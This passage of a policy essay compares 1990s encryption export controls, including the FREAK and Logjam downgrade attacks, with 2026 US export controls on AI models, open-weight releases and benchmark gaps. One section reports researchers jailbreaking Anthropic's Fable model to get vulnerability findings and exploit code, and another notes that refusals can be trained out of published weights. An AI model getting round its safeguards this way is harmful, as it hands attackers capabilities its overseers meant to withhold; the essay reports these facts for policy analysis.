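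4. The browser should have rejected a short key that it had not asked for. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted it.
5. The attacker factored the short key, meaning that they split it into the two prime numbers behind it, which gave them the private key. This took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same short key until someone restarted them, so the attacker could do the work in advance.
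6. The browser encrypted the secret for the session under the short key. The attacker decrypted it and could then read and change the traffic. They could also forge the closing check that would otherwise have exposed the altered request.

When the attack became public, University of Michigan researchers found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA. Users were at risk only if their browser also had the bug.

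Logjam, which David Adrian and colleagues published in May 2015, needed no such bug, because the flaw was in the protocol. It attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which both sides use the same prime number p and base g. The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p, the remainder when g^b is divided by p. The browser picks a secret a and sends g^a mod p. Both can then compute g^(ab) mod p, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper would have to work back from g^b mod p to b, which is infeasible if p is long enough. The attack made p too short:

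1. The browser asked for ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and the attacker changed the request to the export-grade version.
2. The server chose a 512-bit prime and signed it together with g^b mod p. The signature did not cover which version the server thought it was using.
3. The attacker relabeled the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The signature was valid, so the browser accepted the short prime.
4. The attacker worked out b. Most of the calculation depends only on the prime, so they could do it beforehand. The researchers spent about a week on one prime and then needed roughly a minute for each connection.
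5. With b, the attacker could compute the session's keys and forge the closing check.

Among the million most popular web domains, 8.4% of those with secure connections were vulnerable. About 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, so one week of preparation was enough to attack nearly 7% of the popular secure sites.

These short-key options existed because of the export rules, but nobody had to keep them after January 2000. Protocol designers, software makers and server administrators share the blame for leaving them in place for the next fifteen years. The measured shares are of systems exposed to attack, and neither group of researchers reported finding victims. Browser makers fixed both problems by rejecting the short keys.

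### Who was delayed, and for how long?

The controls did not delay the major powers, which used their own ciphers. The National Research Council thought large corporations and rich governments could also develop encryption if they needed it, while small companies and poorer governments were more likely to depend on established vendors. Hostile states were the most important targets, but they were also the least likely to hesitate to pirate American software.

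Foreign security programs did not always protect their buyers from the NSA. The committee read manuals and brochures from the TIS survey and found a British program that accepted a single character as a key. The manual advised using at least six characters, but because the program ignored case, six letters or digits gave only about 2.2 billion possible keys, roughly a five-hundredth of the number in export-grade encryption. The committee had no reason to think that American security programs were better on average.

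For foreign users of American browsers, the controls delayed strong encryption by at most about five years, from the first secure browsers in the mid-1990s to January 2000, and by less for online banking. The delay for email and office software can't be estimated, because nobody knows when their makers would have added encryption without the controls, and it might not have been soon. According to Mozilla's statistics, most pages that Firefox users loaded were unencrypted until around the beginning of 2017, long after export law had stopped being an obstacle.

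How much the intelligence agencies gained from the delay is still largely secret. Minihan told Congress that unencrypted sources were valuable, and a committee with mostly cleared members thought some controls should be kept. A real gain is therefore likely, but no public record shows which intercepts the controls preserved or how useful they were. The agencies had apparently not finished adjusting when the delay ended. In September 1999, more than three years after the committee proposed giving them time, Hamre was still asking for research money to help them cope.

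## How has the availability argument entered US policy on AI models?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to named AI models for the first time, restricting two developed by Anthropic. The company replied the same evening that other companies' models had the capabilities that worried the government. A month later officials were considering restrictions on a Chinese model that anyone could already download, and critics replied that a ban would leave it available to everyone outside the United States. Both replies resemble the software firms' argument of the 1990s. But export law treats Anthropic's models, which the company ran on its own servers, very differently from the Chinese model, which its developer had given away.

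### Weights and hosted models

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers its developer adjusts in training. In an open-weight release, the developer posts those numbers for anyone to download and run. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's servers. Users send prompts over the Internet and get replies, often through an API, an interface that lets other programs use the model.

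| | Encryption source code | Open weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | Instructions a programmer can read | Numbers that nobody can read as instructions | Replies only |
| What a rival needs to make an equivalent | A published description and a competent programmer | Data, expertise and a great deal of computing | Data, expertise and a great deal of computing |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | No | No | Yes, within hours |

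Nobody can rebuild a leading AI model from public documents in their spare time, the way Eric Young wrote SSLeay. The nearest thing to a shortcut is distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

Printing would not help much either. At 3,000 characters a page, a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each would fill more than 130 million pages, while PGP 5.0 took about 6,000 pages. Publishers no longer need paper, though, because current export regulations treat posting on the Internet as publication.

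### Foreign availability after 2018

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of the 1979 Act and is now the statutory basis of the EAR. Congress kept the idea of foreign availability but dropped the old test and its deadlines. The new Act's statement of policy says that unilateral US controls are generally less effective for items widely available from foreign sources. Officials who identify an "emerging" technology for control must also consider its development in other countries.

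Neither provision lifts a license requirement when an exporter shows that a foreign equivalent exists. The Commerce Department's regulations still describe how to file a foreign-availability claim, but the Act exempts export decisions from the law under which courts usually review federal agencies' decisions. An AI company in 2026 therefore had no way to force officials to act on foreign supply, much like an encryption company after Executive Order 13026.

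The EAR's rule on published material protects developers much more. Software and technology that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction are generally outside the regulations, whether or not a foreign equivalent exists. Commerce denied encryption software this exemption in 1996 but has not done the same for model weights.

The Biden administration kept the exemption when it first tried to control weights, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 13, 2025. The rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that excluding published weights left most open-source development uncontrolled. BIS, the export bureau that wrote the rule, reasoned that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models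 less powerful than the best open one. This exemption was in effect an automatic availability test, since each stronger open release, from any country, would have freed more closed models from control.

The test never operated. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the government had no working control on model weights when Anthropic's new models appeared.

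### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it, for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to either model.

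The control was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including American customers. In the 1990s, by contrast, Americans could buy the 128-bit browser that Netscape could not ship abroad.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the capability in the report was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two more weeks of testing, reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities. It added that every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

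Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the only foreign model on that list, so only it would have counted under the old foreign-availability test. GPT-5.5 was still relevant because foreigners could use it without a license, so denying them Fable did little to keep this particular capability from them.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its tests covered only what the jailbreak had exposed. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The government feared that people would reach those stronger abilities, which no rival product matched, through Fable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem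 or withdraw the model. The two sides disagreed about how far the jailbreak went, and a list of comparable models could not settle that.

Four House members, two from each party, raised the availability question in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office. They asked whether other public models, "including open weight models", had the same or similar capability, and whether the Commerce Department had tested all models against the same standard. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, did such assessments.

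### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a license because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms from a copy of the letter that it stated this fear and named China and Russia.

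The first ground is doubtful because the Act ties interim controls to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice, and officials must consider foreign development during that process. The House members asked whether the department had followed it. Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because private notices of this kind are different from license decisions. That answer is reasonable for § 744.22(b), but it does not explain how the models became an identified technology under the Act.

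The second ground covers users in particular countries, but the letter applied to everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, so a Canadian engineer in San Francisco needed the same permission as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

Both grounds also depend on treating the use of a hosted model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely was not an export as long as the user received no source code or technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

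The government could have answered that giving foreigners access to a model amounts to transferring it, because they can distill it. Harvard Law Review finds a good counterexample in the EAR. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but giving them object code does not, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a controlled release.

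Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers its legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's replies could themselves be controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build software for cyberattacks. This argument would cover dangerous replies, but it is a weak reason to block all the others unless the safeguards had largely failed.

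The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software. That exemption seems unlikely to apply, since the public could use Fable but never received its weights.

### Alternatives from abroad, and the reversal

Foreign developers began using the directive to promote their own models almost immediately. On June 13 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and redistribute it, and promised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think the timing was no coincidence. That is plausible for the marketing, but Z.ai must have started building GLM-5.2 before the directive was issued.

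In Japan, a US ally, Sakana AI advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Data Fellows had made a similar claim to customers about ITAR in the 1990s, but for a program that it fully controlled. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a hosted service that passes each task to a changing pool of other models. The company left Fable out of the pool because it was not publicly accessible. A further American control could remove other models, and Fugu would then be only as good as those that remained. Sakana also did not release open weights that customers could keep.

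On June 26 Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the directive's requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 it dropped the requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes the second letter, in which Lutnick based the decision to lift the controls on a new evaluation of the risk of diversion and on Anthropic's commitments. The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it released future models, and disclose malicious use. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back.

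These official reasons do not include the availability of other models. Several news outlets thought worry about foreign rivals had influenced the decision, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* points out that this was their analysis and not the government's explanation. The directive lasted 18 days, so customers had little time to leave and officials had no growth like Brokat's to react to. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it still damaged foreign users' trust in American AI.

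The government's remaining policy for new models was a June 2 executive order under which developers could choose to show officials a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Those tools work on a hosted model because its owner can switch it off.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. On July 20, Uko (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that officials were citing cybersecurity as a reason to ban Chinese models, and that a ban on weights anyone could download might be almost impossible to enforce. Three days later, a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build K3 (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia's chief executive, who has a commercial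 interest in chip sales, disagreed. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials suggested that export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models were coming in retaliation for the alleged distillation.

Export controls were an odd way to keep Kimi K3 out of the US. The model was foreign and already published, and the EAR generally does not cover published software. Washington would have needed another authority, possibly Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign adversaries' information technology. The Harvard essay calls the order a poor basis for controlling Fable because it was designed for imports, but a ban on Kimi K3 would have restricted imports.

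*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, used the availability argument to oppose a ban on Chinese models. It said that developers elsewhere would keep using the models while American researchers fell behind, and that a ban would not reduce the cybersecurity threat because everyone else could still get them. It added that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to respond to an intrusion.

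Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the ban would have been for. It is convincing if the aim was to stop hackers abroad, who would have kept their copies. But officials may also have wanted to keep possible hidden flaws out of American systems, or to make distillation less rewarding. A ban could have partly achieved those aims even with the weights still easy to download, since most companies obey the law and would not want an illegal model in their products.

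The industry answered with an open letter dated July 24, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter compared open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the Internet and which the US military uses. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's reply on safety, that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", because people can breach or misuse closed models too.

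Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI, despite selling mostly closed models, joined over the weekend, but Anthropic had not signed by July 27, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft later put the number of signatories at more than 270. The list is better evidence of the industry's interests than of the risks, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft rents out computers to run them.

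Tech Policy Press agreed that banning open models was a terrible idea but thought the campaign had gone too far. In its view, developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, just as developers of closed models should. Such a rule would be easier to apply to an American publisher than to Moonshot.

By autumn, attention had moved to what developers need before they have any weights to publish. In September, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. In late November, Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reported that limits on advanced chips and protections against distillation could delay the next models from Z.ai and Moonshot until 2027.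 Moonshot estimated that the time between its major releases could double. It is unclear whether Washington had also restricted published weights by early December.

### Are weights speech?

Opponents of a law against publishing or downloading weights would probably argue, as Bernstein did, that source code is speech. They could use Judge Fletcher's reasoning from the Ninth Circuit opinion, but the court withdrew that opinion, so they would need to cite *Junger* for a precedent that still stands.

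Supporters of speech protection for weights can point out that Fletcher accepted code as speech even though it was also functional. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine and alter them and check results, which looks like scientific exchange. Her point that source code needs another program to translate it also applies to weights, which do nothing until another program loads them.

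The procedure also supports their case. The June directive was a private letter, and it remained in force until BIS chose to send another, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If publishing weights is speech, a similar letter forbidding a company to post them would be as open-ended as the encryption licensing that Judge Patel struck down.

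The opposing side reads Fletcher more narrowly, as protecting source code because people use it to explain ideas. People don't write weights themselves or read through 100 billion numbers to learn what the publisher thinks. Researchers do learn from weights by experimenting on them, but biologists learn from cells the same way, and that doesn't make a cell a message. On this reading, weights are closer to object code, which Fletcher gave no opinion on. Judge Nelson's dissent also fits weights well, since most people download a model to run it.

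The narrower reading seems stronger for a commercial model. The broader one is more persuasive for a researcher who publishes altered weights to document an experiment, and a court could protect her without protecting every release. Moonshot would have a weaker claim than an American developer or researcher, because foreign companies acting abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. Its American users could still claim a right to receive what it publishes. The Supreme Court recognized such a right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about Communist literature mailed from abroad.

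The emergency-powers law behind Executive Order 13873 protects "informational materials", which might cover weights even if the First Amendment did not. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June directive and argued that Fable and its outputs were such materials. The argument was hard to win because Lutnick had relied on the 2018 Act, which has no such protection. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after the suit. The argument would fit a ban on Kimi K3 under Executive Order 13873 much better.

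The speech question also affects whether a judge would have to consider availability. If weights are not speech, courts will probably defer to officials about whether a control is useful, as Judge Richey did in Karn's case. If they are, the government may have to meet the standard the Sixth Circuit cited in *Junger* and show that its restriction would actually reduce a real harm. That would be hard to show for weights that people could download just as easily from a server in another country.

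## Do allied states publish open-weight models comparable to the restricted ones?

By late 2026, a company in one allied country had published a model comparable for some tasks. On October 29, the French company Mistral posted the weights of Mistral Large 4 for anyone to download. The model came close to the best Chinese open-weight models available that week in coding and in finding software flaws, but on a broad set of tests it scored less than half as high as the best closed American models.

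### What allied developers have published

Mistral has released open models since 2023, the year three French researchers founded it in Paris. Its main recent ones are these:

| Model | Weights published | Number of weights | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 16, 2026 | 119 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 29, 2026 | about 1 trillion | Mistral's own, adapted from the MIT license |

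All three can be downloaded from Hugging Face, and the smallest takes up 242 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*). Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and share the files, including for profit. The new license is slightly more restrictive. It lets a company run the model internally or build it into a product without asking, but the company needs a separate license from Mistral if its business is selling customers direct access to models (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*).

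Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch, on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centers. A developer who instead starts from someone else's weights inherits any hidden flaws in them and can't count on getting a better starting point next year. The city of Rio de Janeiro faces both risks with its model, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen. But outsiders have to rely on Mistral's word that it trained Large 4 from scratch. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information about that model's training data, and without such data, outsiders can't rule out that a model was trained partly on other models' answers.

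No other ally had a stronger model than Large 4 in October. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview version of Large 4 ranked as the best model from outside the United States and China. Any Canadian, South Korean, Japanese, Swiss or Emirati model in the comparison therefore ranked lower. One of those might still be better at a particular task, such as working in Korean, but if Large 4 is too weak to undermine a control on general ability, they are too.

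Fugu, the Japanese service advertised in June as free of export-control risk, doesn't belong on the list because it has no open weights and relies on other firms' models.

### The gap in points

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter. Version 5 came out on October 27, two days before Mistral posted its weights, and the scores at the end of that week were as follows:

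| Model | Developer | Can anyone download it? | Score | Lead over Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, US | No | 59 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | No | 58 | 32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Since November 5 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | No | 36 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Yes | 32 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Yes | 32 | 6 |
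| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Yes | 26 | – |

Large 4 was thus only six points behind the best Chinese models downloadable that week. A week later, Moonshot published the weights of its flagship, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports, and the gap grew to 20 points.

Large 4 compares even less well with American models when price is included. Most leading models let users choose how much effort the model puts into an answer. At its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 35 and cost an average of $0.98 a task, while Cornelißen gives $2.06 for Large 4. A customer who cared only about results and price, and who trusted Anthropic to keep the service running, would have had no reason to choose the French model.

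The gap is much smaller in some kinds of coding. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether a model can complete multi-step programming jobs by typing commands into a computer. Large 4 scored 41%, one point above GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). In a blind comparison of code that Mistral paid for, graders preferred Large 4 to each of three Chinese open-weight models, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of the prompts.

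Mistral's claim to have the best open model for coding was fragile, though. It rested partly on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code changes. Mistral reported 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis ran the same test with its own setup and gave DeepSeek's October version 28%. A lead of less than half a point means little when a different setup or a newer version can move a score by nearly nine points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 67% on Terminal-Bench before Mistral published, so Mistral led among downloadable models for one week.

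### Why the size of the gap depends on the tests

When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its tests, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The models can hardly have changed that much overnight, so most of the increase must come from the new tests.

There are good reasons to trust the larger figure more. A test can no longer separate the leading models once they all get nearly everything right, and Artificial Analysis had dropped a well-known science test for this reason in September. Developers can also tune a model to public questions, but 60% of the version 5 index comes from tests with private questions or answers. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks the industry is much better at raising scores than at choosing tests worth raising them on (*Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, 2026).

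An average also hides how much a model's performance varies between tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest Terminal-Bench score of any model Artificial Analysis measured, open or closed. On a test of scientific research tasks in the same kind of environment, it scored 34%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. The best score on that test among models whose weights were public in late October was 13%. The choice of test can therefore determine whether open models appear to have caught up.

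Policy arguments often state the gap in months. To calculate it, a researcher has to find the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score on the same tests, then count the months from that date to the open model's release. If an American model had first matched Large 4's score of 26 at the end of February 2026, Large 4 would have been eight months behind. The October results give the gap only in points. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside them, which is better suited to estimating the gap in months because it tracks models over time on one continuous scale.

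Even with such a scale, the answer depends on which dates the researcher uses. Mistral previewed Large 4 on October 6 and released the weights 23 days later. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after its preview. The date of the weight release is the right one for an argument about foreign availability, because a developer can switch off a preview that runs on its own servers. American companies usually have a model for some time before they sell it, so counting from public releases makes open models look closer to the companies' latest models than they are.

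The gap can also narrow suddenly. Mistral kept training Large 4 during the 23 days between the preview and the release of the weights, and the model's Terminal-Bench score rose from 28% to 41%. An estimate of the gap made at the preview would have been out of date before the release.

### What the scores miss about dangerous abilities

None of the nine tests in the index measures whether a model can help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. A government that restricts AI because of those dangers needs other evidence. Artificial Analysis's separate Cyber Index provides some for cyberattacks, measuring how well models find, confirm and repair software flaws. On Mistral's own chart, Large 4 scored 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. Still, Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice president, told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model in this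 field.

One part of that index requires a model to reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it. The preview of Large 4 scored 82% on this part, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero.

The American models scored near zero because they refused the task. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, points out that the result measures refusal policy as well as skill. This is a serious problem for applying a comparability test. The June dispute over Anthropic's models was about what they could do once someone got past their safeguards, and a public test that leaves the safeguards on doesn't measure that. Large 4's 82% is evidence of what it can do, but the near-zero scores are almost no evidence of what the American models can do, so Large 4 might be far behind them at attacking software or fairly close.

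Safeguards raise a second difficulty. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. But anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, as Maier notes, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how hard that is. Mistral had seen signs during the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and it planned to tighten the safeguards over the following months. Someone running their own copy gets those improvements only by switching to a new version, as Cornelißen observes, and an attacker wouldn't switch.

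Further training can add abilities as well as remove refusals. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July, scored 21% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to a report on a Chinese technology site (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), Moonshot trained K3 further and changed part of its design to make K3.1 Pro, which scored 67%. Few outsiders have the computers and the skill to do the same. Still, the example suggests that a model's score at release can badly understate the abilities people will eventually get from its published weights.

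Autonomy is harder still to test. Terminal-Bench checks whether a model can complete a defined job, so a high score is some evidence that it can work through many steps alone. It doesn't show how the model behaves over days, or whether it works around restrictions that get in its way. Agent Arena, a ranking based on real use, estimates how much better each model does than the average model, using signals such as users' complaints, corrections and confirmations that a job is done. In more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro, which had the top score on Terminal-Bench, came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

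### The four-part test for Mistral Large 4

The four parts of the export regulations' test sort the evidence about Large 4 as well as they did for encryption.

Mistral Large 4 is **available in fact**. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, and others have already copied it. Unsloth, another developer, has published a converted version, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, for programs that run models on a user's own machine. Hugging Face is an American company, so Washington could try to make it remove the files. Mistral could then post them on a server in France, and people who had downloaded them would keep their copies.

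**From a non-US source.** This holds for the model, if Mistral's account of the training is right, though not for the Nvidia chips.

**In sufficient quantity.** Anyone who could copy an encryption program could also run it on their own computer. Copying a large AI model is also nearly free, but running it isn't. Cornelißen reports that the standard version of Mistral's Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors. A compressed version runs on four (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). 问舟 gives the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a bigger model, as 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, and concludes that being able to download it is far from being able to run it.

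How much is sufficient depends on the user. A criminal group or an intelligence service needs only one working copy and can easily afford to rent the eight processors to run it. A country that wanted to replace American AI services for millions of people would need thousands of processors. Its smaller companies would mostly use a hosted version, and that supply depends partly on American companies. When Large 4 was released, only Mistral and three American companies, OpenRouter, Nvidia and Microsoft, offered access to it. Mistral's license also bars other hosting firms, including European ones, from selling access without its permission.

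Large 4 is comparable to the leading Chinese models in some coding and security work, but not to the leading American models overall. Nobody can tell from public results how it compares for cyberattacks.

Whether all this makes a control ineffective depends on what the control is for:

| Aim of the control | Does Large 4 defeat it? |
|---|---|
| Put pressure on foreign customers by cutting off American models | Largely, for those who can run their own copy |
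| Keep the most capable general models from foreigners | No |
| Keep attackers from getting AI help with software flaws | In part, and the Chinese models already did so |
| Keep Chinese models out of American products | No, and it makes the ban easier to obey |

If Washington had cut off Claude Opus 5.5 in November, as it had cut off Fable in June, a Frankfurt bank that used Opus to maintain software could have moved the work to Large 4 on its own computers. The code would have been noticeably worse, but the work would have continued, and no later order could have stopped it. Stock made this the center of his sales pitch, telling Nolan that once weights are public "it’s impossible to cut off access". That is true of the weights themselves, but the bank would still have lost Opus's advantage over Large 4. If the order was meant to deny foreigners that advantage, it would have worked.

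Mistral's Large 4 adds less to the case against controls on attackers than its scores suggest, because the weights of stronger Chinese models were already public. The Biden administration's abandoned rule would have exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. If officials had applied it with this index, Large 4 would not have exempted any more models, since two Chinese models already scored higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a week later, would have raised the exemption threshold from 32 to 46.

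The French model matters more to people who can't or won't use Chinese ones. Stock suggested to Nolan that Chinese models might face export controls and might contain hidden changes that leak a company's secrets. Stock was selling a rival product, but some banks and government agencies do have these worries. For them, Large 4 is the best downloadable model. It also weakens one objection to banning Kimi K3 in the United States, that American developers would be left without good open weights. They would have had a French substitute, though a weaker one.

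## Does the encryption precedent apply to a regime that restricts AI?

The encryption precedent applies in part. Nobody can recall published weights, just as nobody could recall PGP. But a developer needs thousands of specialized chips to make a leading model, and a few governments control the supply. A regime could therefore delay a foreign AI model far more than anyone could have delayed SSLeay. Once the model was public, though, it could undermine an AI ban much more than foreign encryption programs undermined the export controls of the 1990s.

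### The regime in question

Suppose a group of states permits only narrow or tool-like AI, such as programs that read X-rays or translate documents, and bans more general systems that can pursue goals on their own for days. France, an ally, does not join, and a French company publishes the weights of a model that the group bans.

No such regime existed in December 2026. The most detailed draft of something similar is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.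 People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars.

The draft limits computing because inspectors can track expensive, specialized chips, and nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous. The limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computing. The 3,800 processors that Mistral used for Large 4 would pass the limit in about three days if each did 10^15 useful calculations a second.

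### The case that the precedent applies

The most common argument for applying the precedent is that software spreads despite controls. Security Boulevard's *Trying to Control AI is Like Holding Sand* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear materials, which need special facilities and closely controlled supply chains, and cites the end of the encryption controls as evidence. The contrast fits published weights well, but training them does require special facilities.

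Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, makes the argument more carefully. He thinks export controls are most likely to work on physical equipment that governments can find, and that even there they only cause delay. Weights cost almost nothing to copy and are already all over the world. He therefore expects a ban on open models to do little to China while protecting a few American companies from competition.

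Supporters of the precedent also say controls mostly hurt the people who obey them. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) recalls ordering an OpenBSD CD from Sri Lanka, with a T-shirt printed with German-written code for a strong cipher. Weeraman argues that the controls bound only American vendors and their overseas customers, because strong encryption was already available abroad. But those customers were the people whose messages the NSA wanted to read, and most of them used weak browsers for years.

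The commercial argument is stronger. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, accepts that export restrictions can work for a while, but objects that blocked customers look for other suppliers, who tend to stay in business afterward. Brokat's growth in Germany fits that pattern. The Carnegie Endowment notes that American controls on commercial satellites may also have helped rival space industries grow. Satellites are a closer match for AI than encryption is, because they are expensive and few companies can build them. If the satellite controls did help rivals, high entry costs won't necessarily keep foreign competitors out.

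Allies might also refuse to cooperate, or cooperate only nominally. In 1998 the Wassenaar members accepted a limit on boxed encryption programs but kept their exemption for free ones. Tech Policy Press warns that if allies see American AI controls as protectionist or unpredictable, they may start building their own alternatives.

Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the reversal of the June 2026 directive against Anthropic showed how hard it is to sustain a restriction while others offer comparable abilities. That may be right, but officials gave other reasons for the reversal, so it is weaker evidence than the directive's critics suggest.

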